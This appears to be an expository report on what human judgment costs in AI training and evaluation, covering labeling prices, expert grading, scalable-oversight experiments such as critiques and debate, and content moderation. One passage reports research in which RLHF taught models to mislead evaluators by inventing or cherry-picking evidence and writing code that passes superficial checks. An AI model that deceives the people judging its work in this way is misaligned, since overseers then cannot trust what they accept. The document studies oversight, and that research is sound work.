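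Training on a model's judgments is generally called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared it with training on human labels, using a model that wrote summaries. People preferred the summaries of the model trained on AI labels to those of a baseline model 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the model trained on human labels. The researchers estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

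Other researchers check AI labels by measuring how well they match human ones. In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024), people and the model GPT-4 each chose the better of two texts in 200 pairs. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.17 between people and 0.22 between people and GPT-4. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute. It did no worse than another person, but both numbers are low, and it is easy to match the level of agreement between people who barely agree.

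*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes how researchers have also reduced the human work of labeling individual steps, first by constructing labels automatically and more recently by using formal verification tools, which check a step by strict logical rules. One way to construct a label is to let the model continue from a given step many times and count how often it succeeds. This method suits mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. It is less reliable for agents, because it is often unclear until much later whether a single action was right.

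People then check a sample. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that its researchers checked 450 automatic step labels and corrected 46, about 10 percent. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a model to search for information and answer questions, the researchers reviewed 50 of the model's attempts and agreed with 84 percent of the AI's step labels. A frontier AI model did a second audit, in which agreement corrected for chance was 0.82 for final answers but only 0.12 for the reasoning in between. The researchers attribute the low figure to how subjective it is to judge whether a thought was useful.

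Spot checks of this size measure common mistakes well but often miss rare ones. Suppose an AI labeler makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 labels. About 64 percent of the time, a random check of 450 labels would include no such mistake, so even a perfect reviewer could not catch it.

People still write the principles and rubrics, and they still check samples. This takes far fewer hours than labeling everything, but a mistake does more damage because a badly worded principle can affect every label the model produces, while a careless labeler spoils only one comparison. AI critics can also point out errors to human labelers, as in the sandwiching experiments in the next section.

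### Experts as graders

In evaluations, human time is harder to replace, because the purpose is to find out whether the model is any good. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models answer health questions, relies on physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each rubric item states a criterion worth positive or negative points, and the grader decides whether the answer meets it. A physician therefore makes a series of yes-or-no decisions instead of giving one overall mark.

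In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged the same criterion for the same answer, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases.

OpenAI's automated grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. It scores 0.709 on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, so a grader can't do well just by choosing the more common label. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated this check on 3,000 graded responses and got 0.707. The study then used the grader to apply 41,180 criteria to Google's AI-written answers to medical questions. At one minute per criterion, the same job would take a physician 686 hours.

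Another check, in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, was less favorable. On 52 of the original English cases, the automated graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. On the Japanese answers, two physicians gave the same label 74 percent of the time, but small disagreements added up, and their total scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235 out of a maximum of 1. A difference that large could easily hide a real improvement in a model if only a few cases were graded.

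*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, had the most human grading of the three. A group of 90 physicians and a group of 45 each made 82,500 decisions on the same items. The automated grader scored 0.84 when compared with one group's decisions and 0.81 with the other's. Few organizations could repeat that much human grading for every new model, which is why they want an automated grader.

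Office work takes much longer to grade. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on assignments from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Grading an assignment for the first time took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at median wages, compared with 404 minutes and $361 for doing the assignment.

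Checking therefore took 27 percent as long as doing the work. This gives a simple test of when a model saves an expert time. Suppose the expert checks every piece of the model's work and redoes the ones that aren't good enough. The time per assignment, leaving out the few minutes the model needs, is

109 + (1 − *w*) × 404 minutes

where *w* is the share of the model's work that is good enough. This is less than 404 minutes only if *w* is above 27 percent. GPT-4o beat the human expert's work 12.5 percent of the time, so using it would have slowed the experts down. GPT-5 won 39 percent of the time, which made them about 12 percent faster. Patwardhan and colleagues count only outright wins as good enough, and they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes that the expert misses.

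Two human graders agreed 71 percent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with a human one 66 percent of the time. The automated grader, itself built on GPT-5, did worse on the output of capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favor their own answers. OpenAI recommends human grading as the main method. Human grading took nine comparisons on each of 220 assignments, or 1,980 comparisons per model, and each comparison took more than an hour.

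Some tests need experts to supply a reference point. GPQA, the set of doctoral-level science questions from the first section, has 448 questions in its main version. Three skilled non-experts attempted each question, for more than half an hour on average, to show that a web search was not enough to answer it. Their attempts took over 670 hours in total, not counting the time of the experts who wrote and checked the questions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, times skilled people on the same tasks it gives to the agents. For HCAST, its 2025 collection of mostly software tasks, 563 human attempts took more than 1,500 hours, or nearly three hours each.

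### The price list

Two smaller projects reported what they paid ordinary labelers. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, tried out 50 people with university degrees, kept 16 and paid them $16 an hour. Each pair of answers got four labels. *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (2024) paid three freelancers $135 each, or about $1.30 per task, to rate and rank explanations in 104 tasks. The work took each of them seven to ten hours.

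| Source | Judgment | People | Amount | Time and cost | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Better of two clips | Contractors | 700 to 5,500 per task | 3–5 seconds, 0.7 cents | – |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranking 4–9 answers | About 40 contractors | 33,000 prompts | – | 73% |
| Lightman and colleagues | Each step of a solution | Trained labelers | 800,000 steps | – | – |
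| *Llama 2* | Better of two answers | Vendors' labelers | 1.4 million pairs | 2.5 minutes (estimate) | – |
| *HREF* | Better of two answers | 16 graduates | Four labels per pair | $16 an hour | 60–74%, by category |
| *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* | Rating three explanations | 3 freelancers | 104 tasks each | 4–6 minutes, $1.30 | 0.17 (chance-corrected) |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | One rubric criterion | 186 physicians | 60,896 decisions | – | 77.5% of cases unanimous |
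| *JHealthBench-L* | One rubric criterion | Two physicians per case | 977 criteria | – | 74% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Better of two work products | Experienced professionals | 220 assignments | 109 minutes, $86 | 71% |

The most expensive judgment in the table costs about 12,000 times as much as the cheapest, but agreement rates vary much less. Contractors ranking chatbot answers, physicians applying a rubric and professionals comparing office work all agree roughly three quarters of the time. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but paying for expertise apparently does not increase agreement.

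Labs probably pay more than median wages. Current figures come mostly from Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, and from people who write about it, so they deserve some caution. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts average pay for all AI training work in early 2026 at about $31 an hour, with a range of $12 to more than $200. Mercor's *Expert Model Trainer*, a job listing for specialists, offers $50 to $140 an hour. In the listings collected in gadallon's *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, physicians could earn $200 an hour, finance experts $150 and biologists with PhDs $60 to $80.

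The lab also pays the company that supplies the experts. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that experts working through Mercor earn more than $85 an hour on average, and that contractors receive 60 to 70 percent of what customers spend. At those rates, a lab pays about $130 for an hour that earns the expert $85.

Sacra also reports payouts of more than $2 million a day. That is over $700 million a year through a single vendor, far more than Christiano's $36. But the total covers many customers and many kinds of work, so we can't tell from it how much any one lab spends on human judgment compared with computing. The same specialists are also in demand for other work, such as attacking models before release to find their weaknesses.

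### Grading 1,000 items

Suppose a lab wants experts to grade 1,000 items as demanding as the GDPval assignments. Grading each item once would take 1,817 hours and cost $86,000 at median wages. Having a second expert grade every item would double both figures. If the two experts disagreed on 29 percent of items, a third expert would have to settle 290 of them.

| Design | Gradings | Hours | Cost at median wages | Cost at $130 an hour |
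|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 1,000 | 1,817 | $86,000 | $236,000 |
| Two graders | 2,000 | 3,633 | $172,000 | $472,000 |
| Two graders, and a third for disagreements | 2,290 | 4,160 | $197,000 | $541,000 |

The five reviewers from the first section, who have 1,800 usable minutes a day between them, would need 61 working days for the first design and 139 for the last. The number of disputes is approximate because GDPval's 71 percent agreement rate includes half credit for items where only one grader sees a tie. More than 290 items might therefore need a third opinion.

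The value of the extra $111,000 depends on why graders disagree. Suppose every item has a right answer and graders make independent mistakes. If each is right with probability *p*, two of them agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². An agreement rate of 71 percent therefore implies that *p* is about 82 percent. One grader would get 176 of the 1,000 items wrong. With a third grader to break ties, the majority would get 82 wrong. The lab would pay roughly $1,200 for each mistake it removes. That may be reasonable for deciding whether a model is safe to release, but it is a lot for a routine comparison of two versions.

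A cheaper plan is to grade everything once and give a random 200 items to a second grader. At median wages, this adds about $17,000 and lets the lab estimate the disagreement rate to within about six percentage points. The lab can then read the disputed items to see what the graders disagreed about before paying for more grading.

### Disagreements that more graders cannot settle

The calculation fails if there is no single right answer. Suppose 60 percent of qualified physicians think an answer is cautious enough and 40 percent do not, and each would give the same verdict again next week. Two physicians picked at random will disagree 48 percent of the time. A panel of three will pass the answer about 65 percent of the time, so a different panel could easily reverse the result. A panel of 101 would almost always pass it. The larger panel makes the verdict more stable, but it doesn't show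 that the 40 percent who disagree are wrong.

In training, a majority vote can hide a disagreement that matters. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of text that disproportionately affects a minority group, where a developer may want to give that group's labelers more weight. More labels would show more clearly that the groups disagree, but someone would still have to choose whose judgment the model should follow. Some differences are a matter of taste. The freelancers who rated explanations barely agreed beyond chance, and the researchers attributed this to personal preferences about how a conversation should go.

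Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians' disagreements in HealthBench are harder to explain as honest differences over uncertain medicine. Differences in physicians' leniency account for only 2.4 percent of the variation in labels. Leaving out the votes of the seven physicians whose grading stood out most lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion accounts for 16 percent of the variation, and the other 82 percent depends on the particular case and how the individual physician responded to it.

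Separately, panels of physicians had tagged some cases as uncertain. The odds that physicians disagreed were more than twice as high when the question was ambiguous or left out context, but no higher than usual when the medicine itself was uncertain. Adding a patient's age or medication to a question costs much less than adding a third physician, so it makes sense to try adding context first. This would not remove most of the disagreement, because missing information explains only about 3 percent of the variation.

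Much of the rest could be real differences in judgment, or it could be the same physician giving different answers on different days. The HealthBench data don't show which, because each physician judged each item only once. A lab could find out by asking some graders to repeat part of their work a few weeks later. If they often contradict themselves, averaging more labels will help. If they give the same answers again and still disagree with their colleagues, the lab has to choose a standard and write it into the rubric.

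### When the answer key is wrong

Grading is simpler when each question has one checkable answer, but somebody has to work that answer out first. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics from specialists in subjects ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighboring specialty much longer. The researchers asked for numerical answers, which they could check directly, because having a language model decide whether two formulas were equivalent would have added errors.

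OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for $116, or $2.33 per problem. Eight hours of an expert's time at $85 an hour costs $680, nearly 300 times the model's cost per problem. In Christiano's experiments, human labels cost about one and a half times as much as the computing.

Astra's score was lower at first because several more of its answers did not match the key. The researchers took those answers back to the physicists who had contributed the problems, and the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected the errors, Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases.

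This is the base-rate problem from the first section, with the answer key as the reviewer. Suppose the key is wrong on four problems out of 50 and the model is wrong on one other. The key then marks five of the model's answers wrong, and four of those are false alarms. If the model failed half the problems, the same four errors in the key would matter much less, because most of the answers marked wrong would be wrong. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent mistakes will be mistakes in the key, and resolving each one may take a specialist most of a day.

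The search for errors was also one-sided, because Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts only when Astra and the key disagreed. If Astra's answer and the key had the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have had a reason to recheck it. Some of the experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions, which makes a shared mistake more likely. To look for such mistakes, someone would have to solve a sample of the problems marked correct from scratch, without AI. Ten problems would take up to two working weeks of expert time and probably several physicists, since few specialists could handle more than a fraction of the set.

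## Sandwiching experiments: can AI help non-experts judge better?

If AI could help non-experts judge a strong model's work as well as experts do, experts would have much less to check. People would also have a way to supervise systems that know more than any expert. Researchers call methods with this aim scalable oversight. In the simplest method, a reviewer questions the model about its answer. In others, an AI writes a critique of the answer, or two AIs argue about it.

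These methods are hard to test on a model that outperforms everyone, since nobody could tell whether the reviewers had judged it correctly. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed testing the methods on tasks that some people can still judge and others can't. The model's ability lies between that of the two groups, so the design became known as sandwiching.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes three roles in a sandwiching experiment. The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but lack the knowledge to do it or check it. The model has most of that knowledge but does not reliably use it as people want. The experts can judge the work properly, but they stay out until the end, and the non-experts are not allowed to use their help, including anything the experts have written.

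Suppose people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. In the inner loop, they try different prompts, ask the same question several ways and compare the answers, stopping when they are convinced that the advice is good. Clinicians then score the advice. In the outer loop, researchers change the method and repeat the experiment until they know whether methods of this kind work, and how often and how badly they fail.

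The design tests whether expert time can be saved, because the experts score the method rather than every item. Having experts grade 1,000 assignments at 109 minutes each, as in the last section, takes 1,817 hours. If non-experts had a method that worked, experts could check a random 100 of their verdicts in 182 hours, enough to measure an accuracy of about 80 percent to within eight points. That saves nine tenths of the expert time but may not save human time overall, because the non-experts still have to judge all 1,000 assignments, and the experts have to return whenever the model or the work changes enough to put the old score in doubt.

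### Exam questions and unread stories

Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest method, a conversation with the model. They hired ten people through the labeling company Surge AI, five for each of two multiple-choice tests. MMLU consists of exam questions from high school to professional level, and QuALITY has questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. The stories normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question, so they needed the model to find the relevant passages.

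Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. They could reset the conversation, which let them ask again without the model seeing its earlier answer.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
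| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the model beat both people alone and the model alone, which is the result researchers hope for in a sandwiching experiment. But the researchers had simplified the design by using an answer key instead of experts and showing participants the right answer after each question, so participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The researchers also left out one person from each of the two groups of five. Working alone, these two people had scored 84 and 89 percent, better than the average participant with the model's help. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of non-experts, but it also removes the people the model was least likely to help.

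The participants also reported how confident they were. With the model, average confidence on MMLU rose from 54 to 80 percent while accuracy rose from 57 to 75 percent, so people went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across five levels of confidence, doubled from 6 to 12 points on MMLU. On QuALITY, where people without the model had badly underestimated their accuracy, it fell from 17 to 7 points.

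Confidence matters because an obvious way to save expert time is to escalate only the answers that reviewers are unsure about. In the combined vote on MMLU, the group reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent on 84 questions, and 81 percent of those answers were right. About 16 of the group's 22 wrong answers were therefore among those it was surest of. Sending the 16 questions with lower confidence to an expert would have corrected about six mistakes. On QuALITY, the same rule would have corrected about three of 14 mistakes.

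### Knowing the answer or copying it

It is less clear how the participants beat the model. Bowman and colleagues report that participants asked the model for separate facts before asking for an answer, asked it whether each option was true or false, and learned to distrust its arithmetic. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the conversations and found that on MMLU, people who sent more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. People probably ask more about harder questions, so this doesn't show that questioning the model did harm. But it suggests a simpler strategy of answering the question if you know the answer and otherwise copying the model.

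A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could go. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. An unaided score of 57 percent means that *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.57, so *k* is about 43 percent. If this person copies the model on the remaining 57 percent of questions, and the model is right on 57 percent of those, the total score is

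0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.755

Participants scored 75.4 percent on MMLU. The match with the predicted score is partly luck, since the model probably did worse on questions that people found hard. Still, participants could have reached that score without any skill at detecting the model's mistakes. On QuALITY, the same calculation predicts 72 percent, but participants scored 77, perhaps because they could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story.

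The strategy also helps less as models improve. If *m* is the model's accuracy, a person who corrects it only where they already know the answer raises accuracy by *k*(1 − *m*). With *k* at 43 percent, the gain is 18 percentage points when the model is 57 percent accurate and less than 3 when it is 94 percent accurate. The gain is smaller if the model's mistakes tend to be on questions the person can't answer either.

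### Critiques

A critique gives the reviewer something specific to check. The reviewer may be able to confirm a flaw by glancing at one sentence, when finding it without the critique could have taken a thorough reading of a long answer.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with summaries of stories and articles. Labelers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight model-written critiques that they could adopt or edit. To check whether labelers were finding real flaws, the researchers had people write some summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden mistake. These writers then checked whether the labelers had found it.

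Labelers found the hidden mistake 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent of the time with the critiques. They did not appear to accept bad critiques just because the model offered them, since the writers judged 71 percent of the assisted group's criticisms valid, compared with 73 percent for the unassisted group. Labelers took only slightly longer with the critiques, mostly because they wrote down more flaws. They found flaws in 78 percent of the model's own summaries with the critiques, up from 54 percent without them.

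Even with help, people missed more than half of the hidden mistakes. Saunders and colleagues also suspect that models can detect flaws that their critiques don't mention. They trained models both to predict whether an answer contained a flaw and to describe the flaw, and found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities was shrinking in larger models. A reviewer who relies on critiques would not learn about flaws that the model detected but left out.

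McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code and comments on possible bugs. For training and testing, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had inserted. The contractors were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, so that the bugs would not be too easy to find.

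Other contractors from the same pool, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed code without help. They took about 50 minutes per review and still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT. The researchers attributed the missed bugs first to the short time spent on each review, then to unfamiliarity with particular code libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the AI's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time.

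When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone but reported fewer bugs that did not exist. They often deleted comments from the draft and less often added their own. Five reviewers with a combined 1,800 usable minutes a day could do 36 such reviews at 50 minutes each. If people mostly weed out false alarms, it may be better to have them check only the bugs the critic reports, but then they would rarely notice a bug it missed.

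### Debate and one-sided advice

In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides. Researchers hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question the adviser.

The first experiments with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a QuALITY story wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Readers without time to read the whole story did no better with the arguments than without them. A second version that also let each side rebut the other did not help either.

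Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, then had human debaters argue over several rounds before a judge who could see only the passages of the story the debaters quoted. Judges reached the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. The debates were also about a third shorter, which probably saved the judges some reading.

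Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges answered 88 percent of questions correctly, compared with 60 percent without the story or any advice. Model judges' accuracy rose from 48 to 76 percent. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but a more persuasive consultant misled them more often.

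*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models as judges throughout, so the judging took no human attention and the results are only indirect evidence about people. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned side. Debate also helped compared with the judge answering alone when the judge could not see the text the questions were about, but results were mixed in mathematics, logic and other tasks where nothing was hidden.

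These studies disagree partly because some hide the text from the judge. When only the debaters can read the story, they can supply facts that the judge lacks, and a verified quotation is hard to dispute. When the judge has the same information but can't follow the reasoning, a quotation helps much less. Most real oversight of difficult work is closer to this second case. For example, a reviewer of an agent's code can usually open every file, and the difficulty is understanding what the code does.

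The judge's ability matters too. Parrish's readers had to evaluate two fixed arguments, while Michael's judges could ask questions and request another round. A strong judge can also know more of the answers already. Recchia and colleagues point out that in a later study, better model judges won more debates, but the questions stayed equally difficult, so those judges may have worked out the answers without learning much from the debate.

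The comparison between consultancy and debate also depends heavily on how often the adviser argues for the wrong side. In standard consultancy it does so half the time, so a judge who always trusts it is right only half the time. Real models are usually right. Suppose a judge who hears one adviser decides correctly 95 percent of the time when the adviser is right and 53 percent when it is wrong, while a judge who hears a debate scores 85 and 83 percent in the same cases. These figures are invented, but with an adviser that is right half the time, they give the averages Michael and colleagues measured, 74 percent for consultancy and 84 percent for debate. If the adviser is right 90 percent of the time, consultancy gives 91 percent, debate gives 85, and always copying the adviser gives 90.

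So debate can lower overall accuracy and still be the better safeguard. In this example the judge stops 83 percent of the wrong answers with debate and 53 percent with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern when the consultant could choose its side. Debate had no consistent advantage overall, but judges did better with it when the model was wrong and worse when the model was right.

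### Answers that learn to convince

All of these experiments took the model as it was. In training, however, a model can learn to exploit its judges' mistakes.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how much this matters. They trained two models, one on QuALITY questions and one on programming problems, with a reward that stood in for human approval. Nobody told the models to deceive. People then had 3 to 10 minutes per item to judge whether answers from before and after the training were correct.

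The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the QuALITY reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. On the programming problems, it wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

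The evaluators had little time and no AI assistance, so the experiment does not show that critiques or debate would fail under the same pressure. But a developer who trains a model on assisted judgments would reward answers that the assisted judge approves, even if they are wrong. A sandwiching experiment with a fixed model would not reveal the effect of this training, so researchers would have to repeat the test on a model trained that way.

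### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments of their own in which copying the model's answers was less likely to be mistaken for oversight. They chose questions on subjects most participants would know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. It answered 75 percent of the questions correctly, so copying every answer would score 75 percent.

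In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. For each question, they gave an answer, talked to the model and could then change their answer, which took about seven minutes in total. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options. Accuracy rose from 55 percent before the conversation to 71 percent after, still significantly below the model's own 75 percent.

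Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, so there were 192 mistakes to catch. People ended up with the right answer on 72 of them, a catch rate of 37.5 percent. But their overall accuracy of 71 percent implies that they also rejected about 100 of the model's 576 correct answers, a false alarm rate of roughly 18 percent, so they introduced more mistakes than they fixed.

Some of the 72 were not really catches. In 20 of these conversations, the model itself had switched to the right answer, and a few others were due to slips or prior knowledge. In 40, participants found contradictions in what the model told them or pieced the answer together from its replies. Seeing arguments for both options did not significantly improve people's accuracy overall. It did make them more accurate when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

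Seven minutes may be too short, and participants in the first experiment could not look anything up. For the second experiment, the researchers paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions each. Participants read an answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got a list of questions written by GPT-4 that they could investigate to check its answer.

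The group with the list scored 73 percent and the group without it 74. The participants made 5,088 judgments, which took nearly 1,700 hours and cost $89,000, and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer unread. They also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias and suggest that people took support for any one of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion. The list of questions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40 percent of its entries were likely to help. The list also didn't help the last 39 participants, who were offered a bonus of $15 per correct answer.

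Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73 percent, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that the same 20 minutes might be better spent researching independently and then comparing answers with the model. If an unaided researcher is right 73 percent of the time, the model is right 75 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 62 percent of questions and be right on 89 percent of those. An expert who settled the remaining 38 percent correctly would bring overall accuracy to 93 percent. Their mistakes probably overlap, however, because some questions are hard for everyone. Agreement is also much weaker evidence that an answer is right when the person has already seen the model's answer, as in the Anthropic trial with analysts.

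Wider research on people working with AI has found similar results. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) review of 106 experiments, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Oversight of strong models falls into the second group, at least when the goal is to get the most answers right.

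### Asking the non-expert first

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method that moves the human effort to the start of the task. A user without technical training wants a website but can't describe it precisely or check the finished code. The AI breaks the project into a tree of smaller decisions and asks mostly multiple-choice or ranking questions about each. The user can also answer that they don't know or don't care. After each decision the AI revises the remaining questions, and at the end it writes a detailed specification.

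The researchers started from descriptions of 37 real websites and measured what share of the intended requirements appeared in the specification. With GPT-5, the method captured 67 percent, compared with 50 percent after an ordinary conversation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 55 and 36 percent.

Almost none of this involved people. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played the user, and another model scored most of the results. The researchers chose DeepSeek-R1 partly because GPT-5 and Claude could not convincingly play somebody who says "don't know". It gave the same answer as human annotators 68 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 72 percent of the time. The only human user was a hired non-expert who worked through 10 cases. Their specifications also improved as they answered more questions.

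A simulated user doesn't get tired or start clicking the recommended option to finish sooner, so the experiment can't show how many questions a person would answer carefully. The method may well save time later by preventing the wrong website from being built, but it gives the user no way to check whether the code follows the specification.

### What the help cost in minutes

The studies differ too much to rank the methods, but they show whether better judgments came at the price of more human time.

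| Study | Help | Minutes per judgment | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | AI critiques | Almost the same with and without | 27% of hidden flaws found | 45% |
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | Conversation | – | 57% correct | 75% |
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY | Conversation | Up to 5 | 49% | 77% |
| Michael and colleagues | Debate in place of one adviser | –, but a third less text | 74% | 84% |
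| Khan and colleagues | Debate | – | 60% | 88% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first | Conversation | 7 | 55% (model alone 75%) | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, second | AI answer before research | 20 | 73% (model alone 75%) | 74% |
| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5 | Guided questions | Simulated user | 50% of requirements | 67% |

Critiques of summaries are the clearest success, raising the catch rate by two thirds for almost no extra time. McAleese and colleagues' code reviews are harder to assess, because the AI critic alone caught about as many bugs as the contractors working with it. The contractors mainly reduced false alarms.

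On QuALITY, talking with the model was faster than reading the story but less accurate. People who spent five minutes with the model reached 77 percent accuracy, while people who read the whole story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, reached 94 percent when they pooled their answers. Letting four assisted people vote raised accuracy to 86 percent, but their combined 20 minutes would have been enough for one of them to read the story. If a reviewer has several questions about the same story, reading it is clearly the better use of time.

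Recchia and colleagues' second experiment used more human time per judgment than any other in the table, yet participants did no better than if they had simply copied the model. The five reviewers with 1,800 minutes a day could do 90 such checks, and a manager who saw them spend 20 minutes on each would reasonably think the work was careful.

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. A critic from 2026 would probably find more bugs than CriticGPT, but a current model would also write code with fewer and subtler bugs, so the percentages are poor forecasts of current results. The comparison with copying the model's answers becomes more important as models improve, because any method that uses human time then has to beat a stronger baseline.

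### When no expert can score the result

Sandwiching works only while some people can still judge the answers. After that, non-experts can continue the inner loop, questioning the model and comparing its replies until they are satisfied. But nobody can score their answers in the outer loop, so nobody can tell a method that works from one that only makes people confident. Bowman and colleagues' participants were wrong on nearly a fifth of the exam answers they were surest of, and the researchers knew this only because they had an answer key.

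Saunders and McAleese both used planted mistakes, which can partly replace the experts because the person who plants a flaw knows where it is without solving the whole problem. But people can only plant flaws they understand, so a high catch rate on those is weak evidence about mistakes that no person would have thought of.

Cotra suggested giving groups of different ability the same AI help and comparing the models they train. If the method makes up for missing knowledge, hedge fund analysts and ordinary people should train similar stock-picking models. A large difference would show that the method depends on what people already know. Similar models would be reassuring only if the two groups had not both deferred to the same assistant.

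People can sometimes judge a model's work by waiting for the outcome. After a year, for example, they can check whether a stock-picking model picked well. But a decision that could do serious harm has to be checked before its outcome is known, and some questions, such as whether a model is honestly describing its own aims, may never get a clear answer.

The remaining option is to extrapolate. Researchers could test a method on many tasks while experts can still score them, widen the gap between the non-experts and the model step by step, and see whether accuracy holds up. Bowman and colleagues set the goal of having non-experts succeed on the first attempt, without expert feedback. So far there is little evidence to support such an extrapolation. Non-experts can correct a model by catching its contradictions or drawing on their own knowledge, but only while the model still contradicts itself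 or lacks something they know.

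## Content moderation: what happens when reviewers are scarce

Social media companies have rationed human judgment for years. Their users post far more than anyone could read, so software makes most decisions about what to remove, and paid reviewers, called moderators, judge a small part of the rest. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law, requires the largest platforms to publish how much content they remove, how much of it software removes alone, and how many moderators work in each official EU language. The pandemic created an unplanned experiment in 2020 by sending most of the companies' moderators home.

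### From upload to appeal

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes a process in which software checks posts first. Rate limits stop accounts that act too fast and are probably bots. Matching tools remove copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules. AI classifiers estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. Depending on the result, Meta's systems leave the post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a moderator.

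Escalated posts join those that users have reported. Software ranks the combined queue, and a moderator decides whether each post stays and records which rule it breaks. These records help train the classifiers. Meta can also add the post to its matching list, so one decision may remove many copies.

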